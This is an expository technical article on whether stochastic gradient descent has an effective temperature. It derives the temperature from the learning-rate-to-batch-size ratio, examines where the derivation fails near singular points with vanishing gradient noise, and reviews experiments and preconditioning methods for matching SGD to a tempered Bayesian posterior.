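# The effective temperature of SGD and its failure where gradient noise vanishes

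## Gradient noise, singular points and posterior temperature

Most neural networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. Training adjusts a network's parameters w to make the loss L(w), an average error over n training examples, small. Gradient descent does this by stepping downhill on the loss. Computing the exact slope requires a pass through all n examples, so SGD estimates it from a small random batch, which makes every step slightly wrong. These errors usually keep the parameters moving after they reach the bottom of a valley in the loss, much as heat keeps a particle jiggling at the bottom of a bowl.

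In physics, the probability of finding a particle in a given place at temperature T is proportional to exp(−energy/T), so a hotter particle spends more time at higher energies. If loss is treated as energy, SGD might have a temperature too, which is usually proposed to depend on the learning rate divided by the batch size. This interests statisticians because Bayesian inference, which uses the data to assign a probability to every parameter setting, produces a distribution of the same form. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) worked out how to tune SGD so that the parameters it visits approximate such a distribution. They assumed that the noise hardly changes around the optimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction.

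The idea of an effective temperature is still in use. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats SGD as a sampler whose temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size, provided that the noise varies slowly and does not degenerate. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) apply the temperature only in special cases, such as when the noise is roughly isotropic (has similar variance in every direction). Neural networks have parameter settings, called singular points, where the noise can vanish in some or all directions. The definitions below are needed to examine whether SGD still has an effective temperature at these points.

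### From batches to a noise term

Write ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on example i, so that L(w) is the average of the ℓᵢ. The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of slopes of L, one for each of the d parameters. At step k, SGD picks B examples at random, averages their gradients into an estimate ĝ, and moves

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η ĝ(wₖ), with ĝ(w) = ∇L(w) + ξ.

Here η is the learning rate, B is the batch size, and ξ is the gap between the batch gradient and the full one. The gap averages to zero. Its covariance is C(w)/B, where

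C(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (∇ℓᵢ − ∇L)(∇ℓᵢ − ∇L)ᵀ

is the gradient noise covariance, a d × d matrix. For a unit vector v, the number vᵀC(w)v measures how much the examples disagree about the slope in the direction v. The division by B is the ordinary rule that an average of B independent draws has 1/B of the variance of one draw.

That rule needs a correction if the algorithm draws its batch without replacement from a fixed dataset. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the extra factor as 1 − B/n (with the sample covariance normalized by n − 1), which is close to one for small batches and zero when the batch is the whole dataset. They also stress that changing the batch size scales the noise but doesn't change its shape, which comes from the model and the data.

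For small η, a continuous-time equation is easier to study than the step-by-step rule:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(τC(w)) dW, with τ = η/B.

Time t advances by η at each step, so t = kη. The first term is the downhill drift. In the second, W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose increments over a time s are independent Gaussian draws with variance s in each coordinate, and √(τC(w)) is the matrix whose square is τC(w). The noise ratio τ makes the equation match one SGD step. Over a time η, the drift moves w by −η∇L, and the random term contributes a covariance of τC·η = η²C/B, which equals the covariance of ηξ. With η = 0.1 and B = 100, τ is 0.001, and doubling both η and B leaves τ unchanged.

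*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (Li, Tai and E, 2018) proves that averages of smooth quantities computed from SGD and from equations of this kind agree over any fixed span of time, up to an error that shrinks with η. The match is between distributions, so individual paths need not resemble each other. The noise in each batch need not be Gaussian either. But a temperature describes where SGD ends up in the long run, which a guarantee over a fixed span does not by itself cover. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman show that as η goes to zero at a fixed batch size, the noise disappears from the path and leaves smooth downhill flow. The fluctuations around that flow are of order √(η/B), so any temperature applies only to learning rates that are small but not zero.

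### The posterior and its temperature

Suppose that the network assigns a probability p(y | x, w) to each possible label y of an input x, and that the loss is the average of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) over the training set. Squared error fits this description if the model's labels are Gaussian with variance one around the prediction. A Bayesian starts from a prior density φ(w), multiplies it by the probability of the observed labels, and obtains the posterior, proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL(w)). The tempered posterior has one more dial, the inverse temperature β:

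φ(w) exp(−nβL(w)).

At β = 1, the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) notes that only the prior remains as β goes to zero. A large β pushes the distribution toward the lowest loss. The effective temperature of SGD is the number T, if one exists, for which the long-run density is proportional to exp(−L(w)/T). With a flat prior and T = 1/(nβ), this density would be the same as the tempered posterior.

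Much recent work on the internal structure of networks relies on some version of this match. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) choose training data by its effect on the posterior and then train with SGD. They say in a footnote that the correspondence "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", but their experiments support it in the cases they tried.

### Singular points and the local learning coefficient

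Two matrices describe the local geometry of the loss. The Hessian H(w) is the matrix of second derivatives of L and measures curvature: vᵀHv is large if the loss rises steeply to either side along v. The Fisher matrix F(w) measures how fast the model's predictions change with w. It is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of log p(y | x, w) with respect to w, over inputs x and labels y drawn from the model rather than the training data. A direction v with Fv = 0 is a null direction, along which the predictions do not change to first order.

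A singular point is a parameter setting where the Fisher matrix F has at least one null direction. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) uses the same criterion, calling a model regular at w if F is positive definite there. The older usage, found in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), classifies whole models. A model is regular only if different parameters always give different predictions and F is positive definite everywhere. Neural networks are singular under this definition, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the function. The pointwise definition is more useful for SGD, because SGD is at only one parameter setting at any moment.

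The Fisher matrix detects a degenerate point but does not measure how degenerate it is. For that, singular learning theory, the extension of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe built for such models, counts volume. Take a minimum w*, a small ball around it, and a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

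V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the point is more degenerate.

With one parameter and L = w², the loss is below ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If L = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the intervals measure 0.02 and 0.2, so the quartic one is ten times wider. At ε = 10⁻⁸ they measure 0.0002 and 0.02, and it is a hundred times wider. With d parameters and an ordinary quadratic minimum, λ = d/2. Degenerate minima have a smaller λ. Lau and colleagues give the example of w₁²w₂⁴, which has two parameters but λ = 1/4. The logarithm matters when flat valleys of the same order cross, as in w₁²w₂², where λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

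This volume directly affects the posterior. Among minima with equal loss, the ordinary posterior gives the neighbourhood of each a mass that scales roughly as n^(−λ). With n = 10,000 examples, a point with λ = 1/4 outweighs one with λ = 1/2 by a factor of about ten, constants aside. If SGD sampled this posterior, it would also favour points with smaller λ.

λ is a limit as ε goes to zero, so a real network may look quite different at the distances a sampler explores. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compared LLC estimates with their Fisher counterparts, which include only quadratic curvature, for seven network components at six points in training. The two agreed to within 1.2 per cent at the smallest radius but diverged at larger radii, where quartic terms start to matter.

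### Two ways for the noise to vanish

Squared-error regression shows where gradient noise comes from. Let f(x, w) be the prediction, a single number, and let ℓᵢ = ½(f(xᵢ, w) − yᵢ)². The chain rule gives

∇ℓᵢ(w) = rᵢ(w) ∇f(xᵢ, w), with rᵢ(w) = f(xᵢ, w) − yᵢ.

The gradient for one example is its residual rᵢ, the amount by which the prediction misses the label, times the derivative of the prediction. It follows that

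C(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² ∇f(xᵢ, w)∇f(xᵢ, w)ᵀ − ∇L∇Lᵀ,

while the Fisher matrix on the same inputs is

F(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ, w)∇f(xᵢ, w)ᵀ.

F does not depend on the residuals. At a minimum, where ∇L = 0, the noise can vanish either because the network fits every example exactly, so that all the residuals are zero, or because the derivatives vanish. Zero residuals remove the noise in every direction without changing F. A direction v is a null direction of F exactly when the derivatives along v are zero, and the noise along v then vanishes however large the residuals are.

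In linear regression, the gradient of the prediction, ∇f(xᵢ, w), is the input xᵢ at every w, so the inputs fix the directions of the noise and only the residuals can change its strength during training. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that the noise always lies in the space spanned by the n training inputs, which has at most n dimensions. A linear model with more parameters than examples therefore has noiseless directions throughout training. They warn against treating SGD as Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added isotropic Gaussian noise.

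In a nonlinear model, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights can also vanish. For example, a model with one weight w can predict f = wx or f = w²x. Suppose the inputs have a mean square of one, x² has variance s across examples, and the labels are either pure noise with variance one or exactly zero. The best weight is then w = 0 for all four combinations of model and labels.

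| Prediction | Labels | C(w) | F(w) | H(w) | λ at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wx | noisy | 1 + sw² | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| wx | exact | sw² | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w²x | noisy | 4w² + 4sw⁶ | 4w² | 6w² | 1/4 |
| w²x | exact | 4sw⁶ | 4w² | 6w² | 1/4 |

For f = wx with noisy labels, the gradient noise is nearly constant near the optimum, as Mandt and colleagues assumed. With exact labels, the noise vanishes at the optimum, w = 0, even though that point is regular. For f = w²x, the noise vanishes at w = 0 even with noisy labels, because changing w near that point hardly changes the prediction. If the labels are also exact, the noise variance shrinks as w⁶ as w approaches 0.

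### When the three matrices agree

Theoretical work on SGD often replaces C with F or H, which are easier to handle, and justifies this with an identity for F. The model's label probabilities sum to one for every w, so the second derivative of that sum is zero. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) explains that, as a result, the outer product of the gradient of −log p and the matrix of second derivatives of −log p have the same average over labels from the model. F equals both averages. C uses the outer products and H uses the second derivatives, but both use labels from the data. If the model's label probabilities at w are the true ones, labels from the model and the data have the same distribution, the mean gradient is zero, and C = F = H. Statisticians call such a model well specified, and w its true parameter. In the table, the two noisy cases meet this condition at w = 0, where all three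 matrices equal one for f = wx and zero for f = w²x. At w = 0.1, the singular model f = w²x already has an F of 0.04 and an H of 0.06.

*Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) used this reasoning to argue that C is approximately the Hessian in a trained network. The argument is weak because it assumes that training brings the model's probabilities close to the data's. Suppose a classifier gives probability 0.99 to its preferred label on each of 100 examples. If it is wrong on exactly one of them, the average squared gradient with respect to its output score and the Fisher value are both 0.0099. If it is right on all 100, the Fisher value does not change, but the average squared gradient falls to 0.0001. If it is wrong on two, the average squared gradient is 0.0197. The two quantities agree when the classifier's accuracy matches its confidence, and fitting the training set better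 can make them differ.

Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, raise the same objection for real training sets, where each input comes with one fixed label. To match that distribution, the network must give the label a probability of exactly one, and a softmax output, which is the usual way to turn scores into probabilities, reaches one only with infinitely large weights. H = F therefore requires full certainty in the correct labels, not just the perfect classification of the training set that *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) takes to be enough. In squared-error regression, an exact fit does give H = F at finite weights, because H differs from F only by an average of residuals times second derivatives. But C is then zero, so the equality that still holds at interpolation, where the model fits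 every training example exactly, is H = F, which does not involve the noise.

Misspecification also makes the matrices differ. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, where they estimate the mean of some data with a Gaussian model whose variance is one. H and F are both the identity matrix, while C is the covariance of the data. If the data have variance nine along some axis, C is nine there, and more data will not bring it down to one. The average outer product of gradients at the training labels, commonly called the "empirical Fisher", equals C wherever the mean gradient is zero. They object to the name because this matrix does not, in general, estimate F.

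Measurements on networks fall between the two positions, because H is a fair guide to the shape of C but a poor guide to its size. Thomas and colleagues shrank images to 7 × 7 pixels to compute F, H and C exactly for small classifiers. After an early phase, the three matrices pointed in much the same directions, and F and H were close in size, but C was larger. Zhang and colleagues found that within single fully connected layers, the noise along each curvature direction grows as a power of the curvature, with an exponent between one and two. The exponent was near one for squared error and higher for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. An exponent above one means that flat directions receive even less noise than they would if noise were proportional to curvature. Zhang and colleagues also point out that doubling the loss doubles H but quadruples C, so no universal constant can relate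 the two.

A temperature has to match the size of the noise. In the continuous-time equation, the user picks τ, but it multiplies C(w), and for f = w²x with noisy labels C(w) falls by a factor of about a hundred between w = 0.1 and w = 0.01. Existing theory is most complete for noise that cannot shrink in this way. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, derives a candidate description of how isotropic noise carries parameters toward more singular points, but says that his methods do not immediately extend to noise shaped like the Hessian. Can one number describe the noise of SGD near a singular point, where its strength depends on position and direction?

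## How learning rate over batch size becomes a temperature

One number does describe the noise if its variance is σ² in every direction and at every parameter setting. Then C(w) = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, and the continuous-time equation becomes

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(τσ²) dW.

The long-run density is then proportional to exp(−L/T), with T = ησ²/(2B).

### Deriving the density

Imagine a very large number of independent training runs, and let p(w, t) be the density of runs near w at time t. The slope of the loss carries the runs downhill with velocity −∇L. The noise scatters them, and since more runs wander out of a crowded region than wander in from emptier surroundings, scattering produces a net flow from high density to low. The total flow is

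J = −p∇L − (τσ²/2)∇p.

The factor of one half comes from the way noise spreads a density. Without any slope, the noise adds a variance of τσ² per unit of time in each coordinate, and a flow of −D∇p adds 2D, so D = τσ²/2. Runs do not appear or vanish, so the density at a point changes only through the flow:

∂p/∂t = −∇·J = ∇·(p∇L) + (τσ²/2)∇²p.

This is the Fokker–Planck equation. A density is stationary if the right-hand side is zero, which is certainly the case if J is zero everywhere, so that downhill drift and scattering cancel at each point. Setting J = 0 and dividing by p gives

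∇ log p = −(2/(τσ²))∇L.

Integrating both sides gives log p = −2L/(τσ²) plus a constant, and therefore

p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T), with T = τσ²/2 = ησ²/(2B).

The result holds only if the total probability is finite. For the loss w₁²w₂², the total over the whole plane is infinite because the loss's valleys extend forever along both axes. Bounding the weights, or adding a penalty that grows with them, makes the total finite.

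Zero flow is a stronger condition than stationarity, because a density can stay constant while probability circulates. Even if the noise has a constant shape C, zero flow requires C⁻¹∇L to be the gradient of some function, and for general C it usually isn't. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) cites a 2018 result of Chaudhari and Soatto that the function in the exponent equals the training loss if and only if the noise is isotropic.

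### A case with numbers

For one parameter with loss L = ½w², noise variance σ² = 4, learning rate η = 0.1 and batch size B = 100, the temperature is T = ησ²/(2B) = 0.1 × 4/200 = 0.002. The density of w is proportional to exp(−w²/0.004), a Gaussian with variance 0.002, so w is typically about 0.045 from the minimum. The average loss is T/2 = 0.001.

This case is simple enough to check without the continuous-time equation. Each SGD step multiplies w by 0.9 and adds noise of variance η²σ²/B = 0.0004. In the long run the variance v must satisfy v = 0.81v + 0.0004, which gives v = 0.0021, about 5 per cent above the prediction. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman give the matrix version of this balance. For one direction with curvature h, it reduces to

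v = (T/h) / (1 − ηh/2).

The denominator is there because SGD takes finite steps. Every row of the table has τ = 0.001 and a curvature of 1, so the predicted variance is 0.002 in each.

| η | B | Exact variance of w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.00201 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.00211 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00400 |
| 1.9 | 1,900 | 0.04000 |

At η = 2 the variance is infinite. Higher curvature has the same effect as a larger step. With η = 0.1, a direction of curvature 10 has twice the variance that T predicts. Finite steps therefore make sharp directions look hotter than flat ones, even if the noise is isotropic.

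### Smith and Le's noise scale

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured the strength of SGD's noise with a "noise scale" g = η(n/B − 1), which is close to ηn/B for small batches. The n appears because they summed the loss over the training set instead of averaging it. With isotropic noise, the temperature for the summed loss is gσ²/2, and dividing by n recovers ησ²/(2B). In their units the ordinary posterior has temperature one, so g measures how hot SGD is relative to the posterior.

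They also extended the noise scale to momentum, a variant of SGD that moves along a fading sum of past gradients. If each step multiplies the old sum by m, one gradient eventually moves the parameters by η(1 + m + m² + …) = η/(1 − m) times its value. The temperature becomes

T = ησ²/(2B(1 − m)).

Setting m = 0.9 in the worked case raises T from 0.002 to 0.02 and the exact variance of w to 0.0205. A batch ten times larger would restore the old temperature. Some implementations multiply each new gradient by 1 − m before adding it, so the two factors cancel and momentum does not change T.

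Smith and Le tested the noise scale on a small network with 800 hidden units, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. At a fixed learning rate, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. When they changed the learning rate, the best batch size rose in proportion to it over two orders of magnitude, as expected if performance depends on η/B. Peak accuracy began to fall once η reached about 3, which they attributed to the finite step size.

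The best batch size also grew in proportion to the number of training examples, though only above about 20,000. This trend is weaker evidence for a temperature because, for small batches, the continuous-time equation for the average loss does not depend on dataset size. The noise alone therefore does not imply that a larger dataset needs a larger batch. The trend follows only if the best temperature stays fixed relative to the posterior, which is an extra assumption about generalization.

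Smith and Le acknowledged that the exact Bayesian interpretation of SGD was an idealization. They wrote that SGD would sample from exp(−L/T) if its noise covariance were constant and proportional to the identity, but that the covariance of minibatch noise is neither. They still used the interpretation on empirical grounds, because small batches seemed to steer SGD away from sharp minima much as isotropic noise would.

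### Two minima of different width and depth

Jastrzębski and colleagues reached similar conclusions independently in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*. They pointed out that η and B enter the continuous-time equation only through their ratio, so that runs with the same η/B are coarser or finer approximations to the same random process. They then used the isotropic case to ask which of two minima SGD would favour. Near each minimum, they replaced the loss by a quadratic with Hessian H₁ or H₂ and integrated the density. The ratio of the probabilities is

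P₁/P₂ = √(det H₂/det H₁) · exp((L₂ − L₁)/T).

The square root makes wider minima more likely, but the exponential can outweigh it when a sharper minimum is deeper. Suppose minimum 1 has curvature 1 and loss 0.01, and minimum 2 has curvature 100 and loss zero. The square root alone makes minimum 1 ten times as likely as minimum 2. At T = 0.002 the exponential multiplies that ratio by e⁻⁵, so minimum 2 is about 15 times as likely as minimum 1. At T = 0.02 the exponential is e^(−0.5), and minimum 1 is about 6 times as likely as minimum 2.

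Their published formula has −L/(2T) in the exponent, with T defined as ησ²/B. This implies a temperature four times too high. In the worked case, it would give a variance of 0.008 instead of the exact value, 0.0021. The error does not affect the dependence on η/B, but it would matter to anyone using the formula to match SGD to a posterior.

The formula also assumes that SGD has had time to cross between the minima. Crossing times grow roughly as e raised to the barrier height divided by T. With T = 0.002 and a barrier 0.1 above the starting minimum, this factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Jastrzębski and colleagues said that reaching equilibrium takes exponentially long and that their assumptions were too restrictive for practical training.

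At a singular minimum det H can be zero, and the quadratic approximation breaks down. The n^(−λ) rule for posterior mass becomes T^λ here, apart from logarithms. At T = 0.002, a minimum shaped like w⁴ gets nearly five times the mass of one shaped like w². But this assumes the noise still has variance σ² at the minimum, and for f = w²x the noise vanishes there.

### Experiments that change η and B together

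Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the ratio rule on standard image classifiers. They trained VGG11, a convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with η = 0.001 and B = 128, and again with both values multiplied by five. The learning curves nearly coincided when plotted against passes through the data. They also compared a schedule that cycled the batch size between 128 and 640 at η = 0.005 with one that cycled the learning rate between 0.001 and 0.005 at B = 128. Both schedules vary η/B over the same range, and their curves also matched closely. They repeated each experiment with five random initializations.

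They also compared the ratio rule with one that keeps η/√B fixed. When they increased the batch size from 50 for VGG11 and ResNet56, another convolutional network, scaling η in proportion to B reproduced the small-batch curve more closely than scaling it with √B. They trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, for 300 epochs with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. Higher η/B went with lower curvature at the end of training and better validation accuracy, and runs with the same ratio had similar accuracy.

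Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) turned the rule into a training method in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate during training. Raising the batch size instead usually gave the same training and test curves with fewer parameter updates. They used this method to train the image classifier ResNet-50 to 76.1 per cent accuracy on the large ImageNet dataset in under 30 minutes.

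These results are good evidence that η and B act through their ratio over a useful range, but not that the density is exp(−L/T). The continuous-time equation contains √(τC(w)), so two runs with the same τ have the same distribution whatever C(w) is. For example, the linear model f = wx with exact labels has L = ½w² and C(w) = sw², so its equation is dw = −w dt + √(τs) w dW. This model would pass any test of the ratio as long as the steps were small. Yet w goes to zero for every τ, so the final density is a spike at the minimum, which exp(−L/T) doesn't produce for any positive T.

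Testing the temperature itself would require recording where SGD spends its time over a long run, because matching learning curves don't measure this distribution. If SGD has a temperature T, the logarithm of the density should fall linearly as the loss rises, with the same slope, −1/T, in every direction and region.

### Where the ratio rule stops working

The ratio rule has limits. In *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, multiplying η = 0.1 and B = 50 by the same factor barely changed validation accuracy up to a point, beyond which the accuracy curves separated. The gap was larger with a smaller training set. *On the Computational Inefficiency of Large Batch Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) found that, on one problem, scaling η with B worked better than a fixed learning rate for batches between 256 and 2,048 but worse for larger batches. *Learning Rates as a Function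 of Batch Size* (2020) also reports that the rule holds only up to a threshold.

Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, attribute the threshold to curvature. Gradient descent on a quadratic becomes unstable when η exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, the same limit at which the variance in the worked case becomes infinite. At small B, noise limits the learning rate, and the best η grows with B. Once η nears the stability limit, it can't grow further, so increasing B lowers the temperature. They trained a Wide-ResNet, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, tuning the learning rate for each batch size. The best rate rose in proportion to B and then levelled off. The test accuracy of SGD without momentum was constant up to a batch size of 512 and fell beyond it.

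Batch normalization rescales a network's activations using averages over the batch, so the gradient for one example depends on the others, and the noise covariance need not be C(w)/B. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) treats B as fixed partly for this reason. Smith, Elsen and De instead computed the averages over groups of a fixed size.

Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, mapped the limits in more detail. They solved a perceptron, a linear classifier, trained until it classified every example correctly by a set margin. They found three regimes:

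- With small batches and a high enough η/B, noise inflates the weights in uninformative directions to a size proportional to η/B. The useful weight has to grow larger to compensate, so the final weights depend on the ratio.
- If η/B is small compared with the margin, noise hardly matters and SGD behaves like ordinary gradient descent.
- If B is large and η has grown with it, the first step alone makes the weights larger than the noise would have made them. The outcome then depends on η rather than η/B.

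The batch size at which the first step begins to dominate grows as a power of n, with an exponent that depends on how many examples lie close to the decision boundary. Sclocchi and Wyart found the same three regimes in deeper networks. In a network with five hidden layers that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, this critical batch size grew roughly as n^0.2 when the margin was small.

They call η/B a temperature, but not a thermodynamic one, because training generally does not reach equilibrium. Earlier experiments support this. In *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) trained networks until the loss was exactly zero, at which point SGD stops moving. The noise lengthened training and let the weights grow further from their initial values. The value of η/B at which the noise started to matter fell as a power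 of n, with exponents between about −0.5 and −0.9. So η/B can control the outcome of a run even if the run never reaches a stationary density.

*Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) obtains the continuous-time stochastic equation by sending η and B to zero together at a fixed ratio. A batch must contain at least one example, so η/B can't exceed η, and no actual sequence of training runs can keep the ratio fixed as η goes to zero. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman avoid this problem by keeping B fixed, but they do not claim a stationary distribution for the full nonlinear algorithm. They also assume that the Hessian and the noise covariance are positive definite at the optimum, whereas both are zero there for f = w²x with noisy labels.

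The rule also doesn't carry over to every optimizer. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) tested 216 ways of adjusting the settings of Muon, a newer optimizer, to the batch size in language modelling, and 648 in image classification. The best one differed between the two tasks. In a simplified quadratic model of a related optimizer, the best learning rate grew roughly as √B in directions where noise was strong relative to curvature, but nearly as B where curvature dominated.

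### The premises

The step from η/B to a temperature for SGD rests on six premises.

1. Small steps. The continuous-time equation replaces the actual updates, which requires η times the largest curvature to be far below 2. Near a singular point the drift and the noise can both be tiny, so even small errors in this replacement may matter.
2. Gaussian noise. Brownian motion has Gaussian increments. Smith and Le looked at the gradient of one randomly chosen weight in an untrained network. Across single examples it had two peaks, but averages over 30 examples had one and were only slightly skewed. Smith, Elsen and De derive the ratio rule without this premise, provided that the noise does not have heavy tails.
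3. Equal noise in all directions. This lets a single T balance the drift along every axis.
4. Constant noise across parameters. The derivation moves σ² outside the gradient in the flow J, which is valid only if σ² does not depend on w.
5. Full-rank noise. Every direction must receive some noise. Premise 3 implies this if σ² is positive, but the two can fail separately. Unequal noise might still leave each direction with its own temperature, whereas a direction without noise has nothing to balance the drift.
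6. Enough time to reach stationarity. SGD must run long enough to forget where it started, including any barriers it had to cross.

A user has some control over the first, second and sixth premises. Lowering η makes the steps smaller, a larger batch makes the noise more nearly Gaussian, and a longer run brings SGD closer to stationarity. But a smaller η or a larger B also lowers T, which makes barriers much slower to cross and so delays stationarity. The third, fourth and fifth premises concern C(w), which the learning rate and batch size only rescale, so no choice of them can equalize unequal noise or restore noise where it is zero.

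## Setting SGD's temperature to that of a tempered posterior

Under isotropic noise, SGD matches a tempered posterior with a flat prior if its temperature, T = ησ²/(2B), equals 1/(nβ). Solving for β gives

β = 2B/(nησ²).

With n = 50,000, B = 100, η = 0.1 and σ² = 1, β is 0.04, so SGD has 25 times the temperature of the ordinary posterior. Reaching β = 1 requires a learning rate of 0.004. A larger dataset narrows the posterior but does not change T, so with ten times as many examples, the learning rate would have to be 0.0004.

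β is harder to determine for real training runs. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with batches of 128, a starting learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. Momentum raises T tenfold, so β starts at 0.00512/σ². If σ² were 1, SGD would be about 200 times too hot. But σ² is the variance per parameter, which can be tiny in a large network. If 250,000 parameters shared a total variance of 25, σ² would average 0.0001 and β would be about 51. A run like this also has no single β, because the schedule lowered the learning rate in steps to 1/2,000 of its starting value, which raises β by a factor of 2,000 even if σ² stays fixed.

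Training often adds a penalty on large weights, which acts as a prior φ(w). If the penalty is −(1/n) log φ(w), SGD's density is φ(w)^β exp(−nβL(w)), so the temperature changes the prior too. Keeping the prior unchanged requires a penalty of −T log φ(w). Wenzel and colleagues temper both the prior and the likelihood, whereas *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) tempers only the likelihood. In Gaussian regression, tempering the likelihood is equivalent to dividing the assumed variance of the labels by β.

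### Choosing the learning rate when noise is unequal

Mandt and colleagues asked how close SGD can come to the ordinary posterior if its noise is stronger in some directions than in others. They made four assumptions about the region that SGD visits near an optimum:

1. The noise is Gaussian, because each batch gradient averages many examples.
2. Its covariance C hardly changes within the region.
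3. The continuous-time equation is a good approximation to the steps.
4. The loss is quadratic, L = ½wᵀAw, where w is the distance from the minimum and the Hessian A is positive definite.

SGD's long-run distribution is then a Gaussian with some covariance Σ. The drift toward the minimum shrinks Σ at the rate AΣ + ΣA, while the noise adds (η/B)C. In the long run the two balance:

ΣA + AΣ = (η/B)C.

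For one parameter with curvature h, this again gives the variance T/h. Substituting the posterior's covariance, A⁻¹/n, for Σ makes the left side a multiple of the identity, so a single learning rate can match the posterior exactly only if C is also a multiple of the identity.

For any other C, Mandt and colleagues looked for the closest match. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over points drawn from SGD's density q, where p is the posterior density. It is zero only if the two distributions agree. With D parameters, it equals

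½[n Tr(AΣ) − log det(nA) − log det Σ − D].

Taking the trace of the covariance equation gives Tr(AΣ) = (η/2B) Tr(C), and Σ is proportional to η/B. The terms that depend on the learning rate are therefore (nη/4B) Tr(C) − (D/2) log(η/B), which is smallest at

η* = (2B/n) · D/Tr(C).

Tr(C)/D is the average noise variance per parameter, so this is the β = 1 rule with σ² replaced by that average. At η* the average loss above the minimum is D/(2n), exactly as in the posterior. The shape of the distribution can still be wrong, since some directions may be too hot and others too cold.

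Correcting the shape takes a preconditioner, a matrix P that replaces the learning rate and gives each direction its own step size. Mandt and colleagues proved that

P = (2B/n) C⁻¹

yields samples from the exact posterior under their assumptions. The covariance equation becomes PAΣ + ΣAP = PCP/B. With this P the right side is 2P/n, and Σ = A⁻¹/n makes the left side 2P/n too. Noisy directions get shorter steps, which bring every direction to the temperature 1/n. Storing a full D × D matrix is impractical for large models, so they also proposed a diagonal version with entries 2B/(nCₖₖ).

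Even with a perfect match, sampling takes a lot of computation. Mandt and colleagues argue that, under somewhat stronger assumptions, no method based only on stochastic gradients can draw more than about one independent posterior sample per pass through the data. Consistent with this limit, SGD in one dimension produces about one independent sample every n/B steps, or one pass, when β = 1 and the curvature and noise variance both equal one.

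### How close SGD came in regression

Mandt and colleagues tested these rules on small regression problems. They fitted linear regressions to 4,898 wine ratings with 11 input features and 45,730 protein measurements with 8, and a logistic regression to 245,057 skin-detection examples with 3. The covariance equation predicted the spread of SGD's path well, but that spread need not match the posterior's. The table gives estimated KL divergences, so lower is better.

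| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1,000.9 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| SGLD | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |
| Fisher scoring, full preconditioner | 0.8 | 0.005 | 1.3 |
| Gaussian fitted by gradient descent | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds isotropic noise to minibatch steps, and Fisher scoring combines added noise with a preconditioner. The full preconditioner worked about as well with or without added noise, and Mandt and colleagues concluded that preconditioning matters more than the noise. That conclusion is fair when the full matrix is practical to compute, but without a preconditioner, added noise made a large difference on two of the three datasets. On the protein data, SGLD reached 4.5 and ordinary SGD reached 1,000.9.

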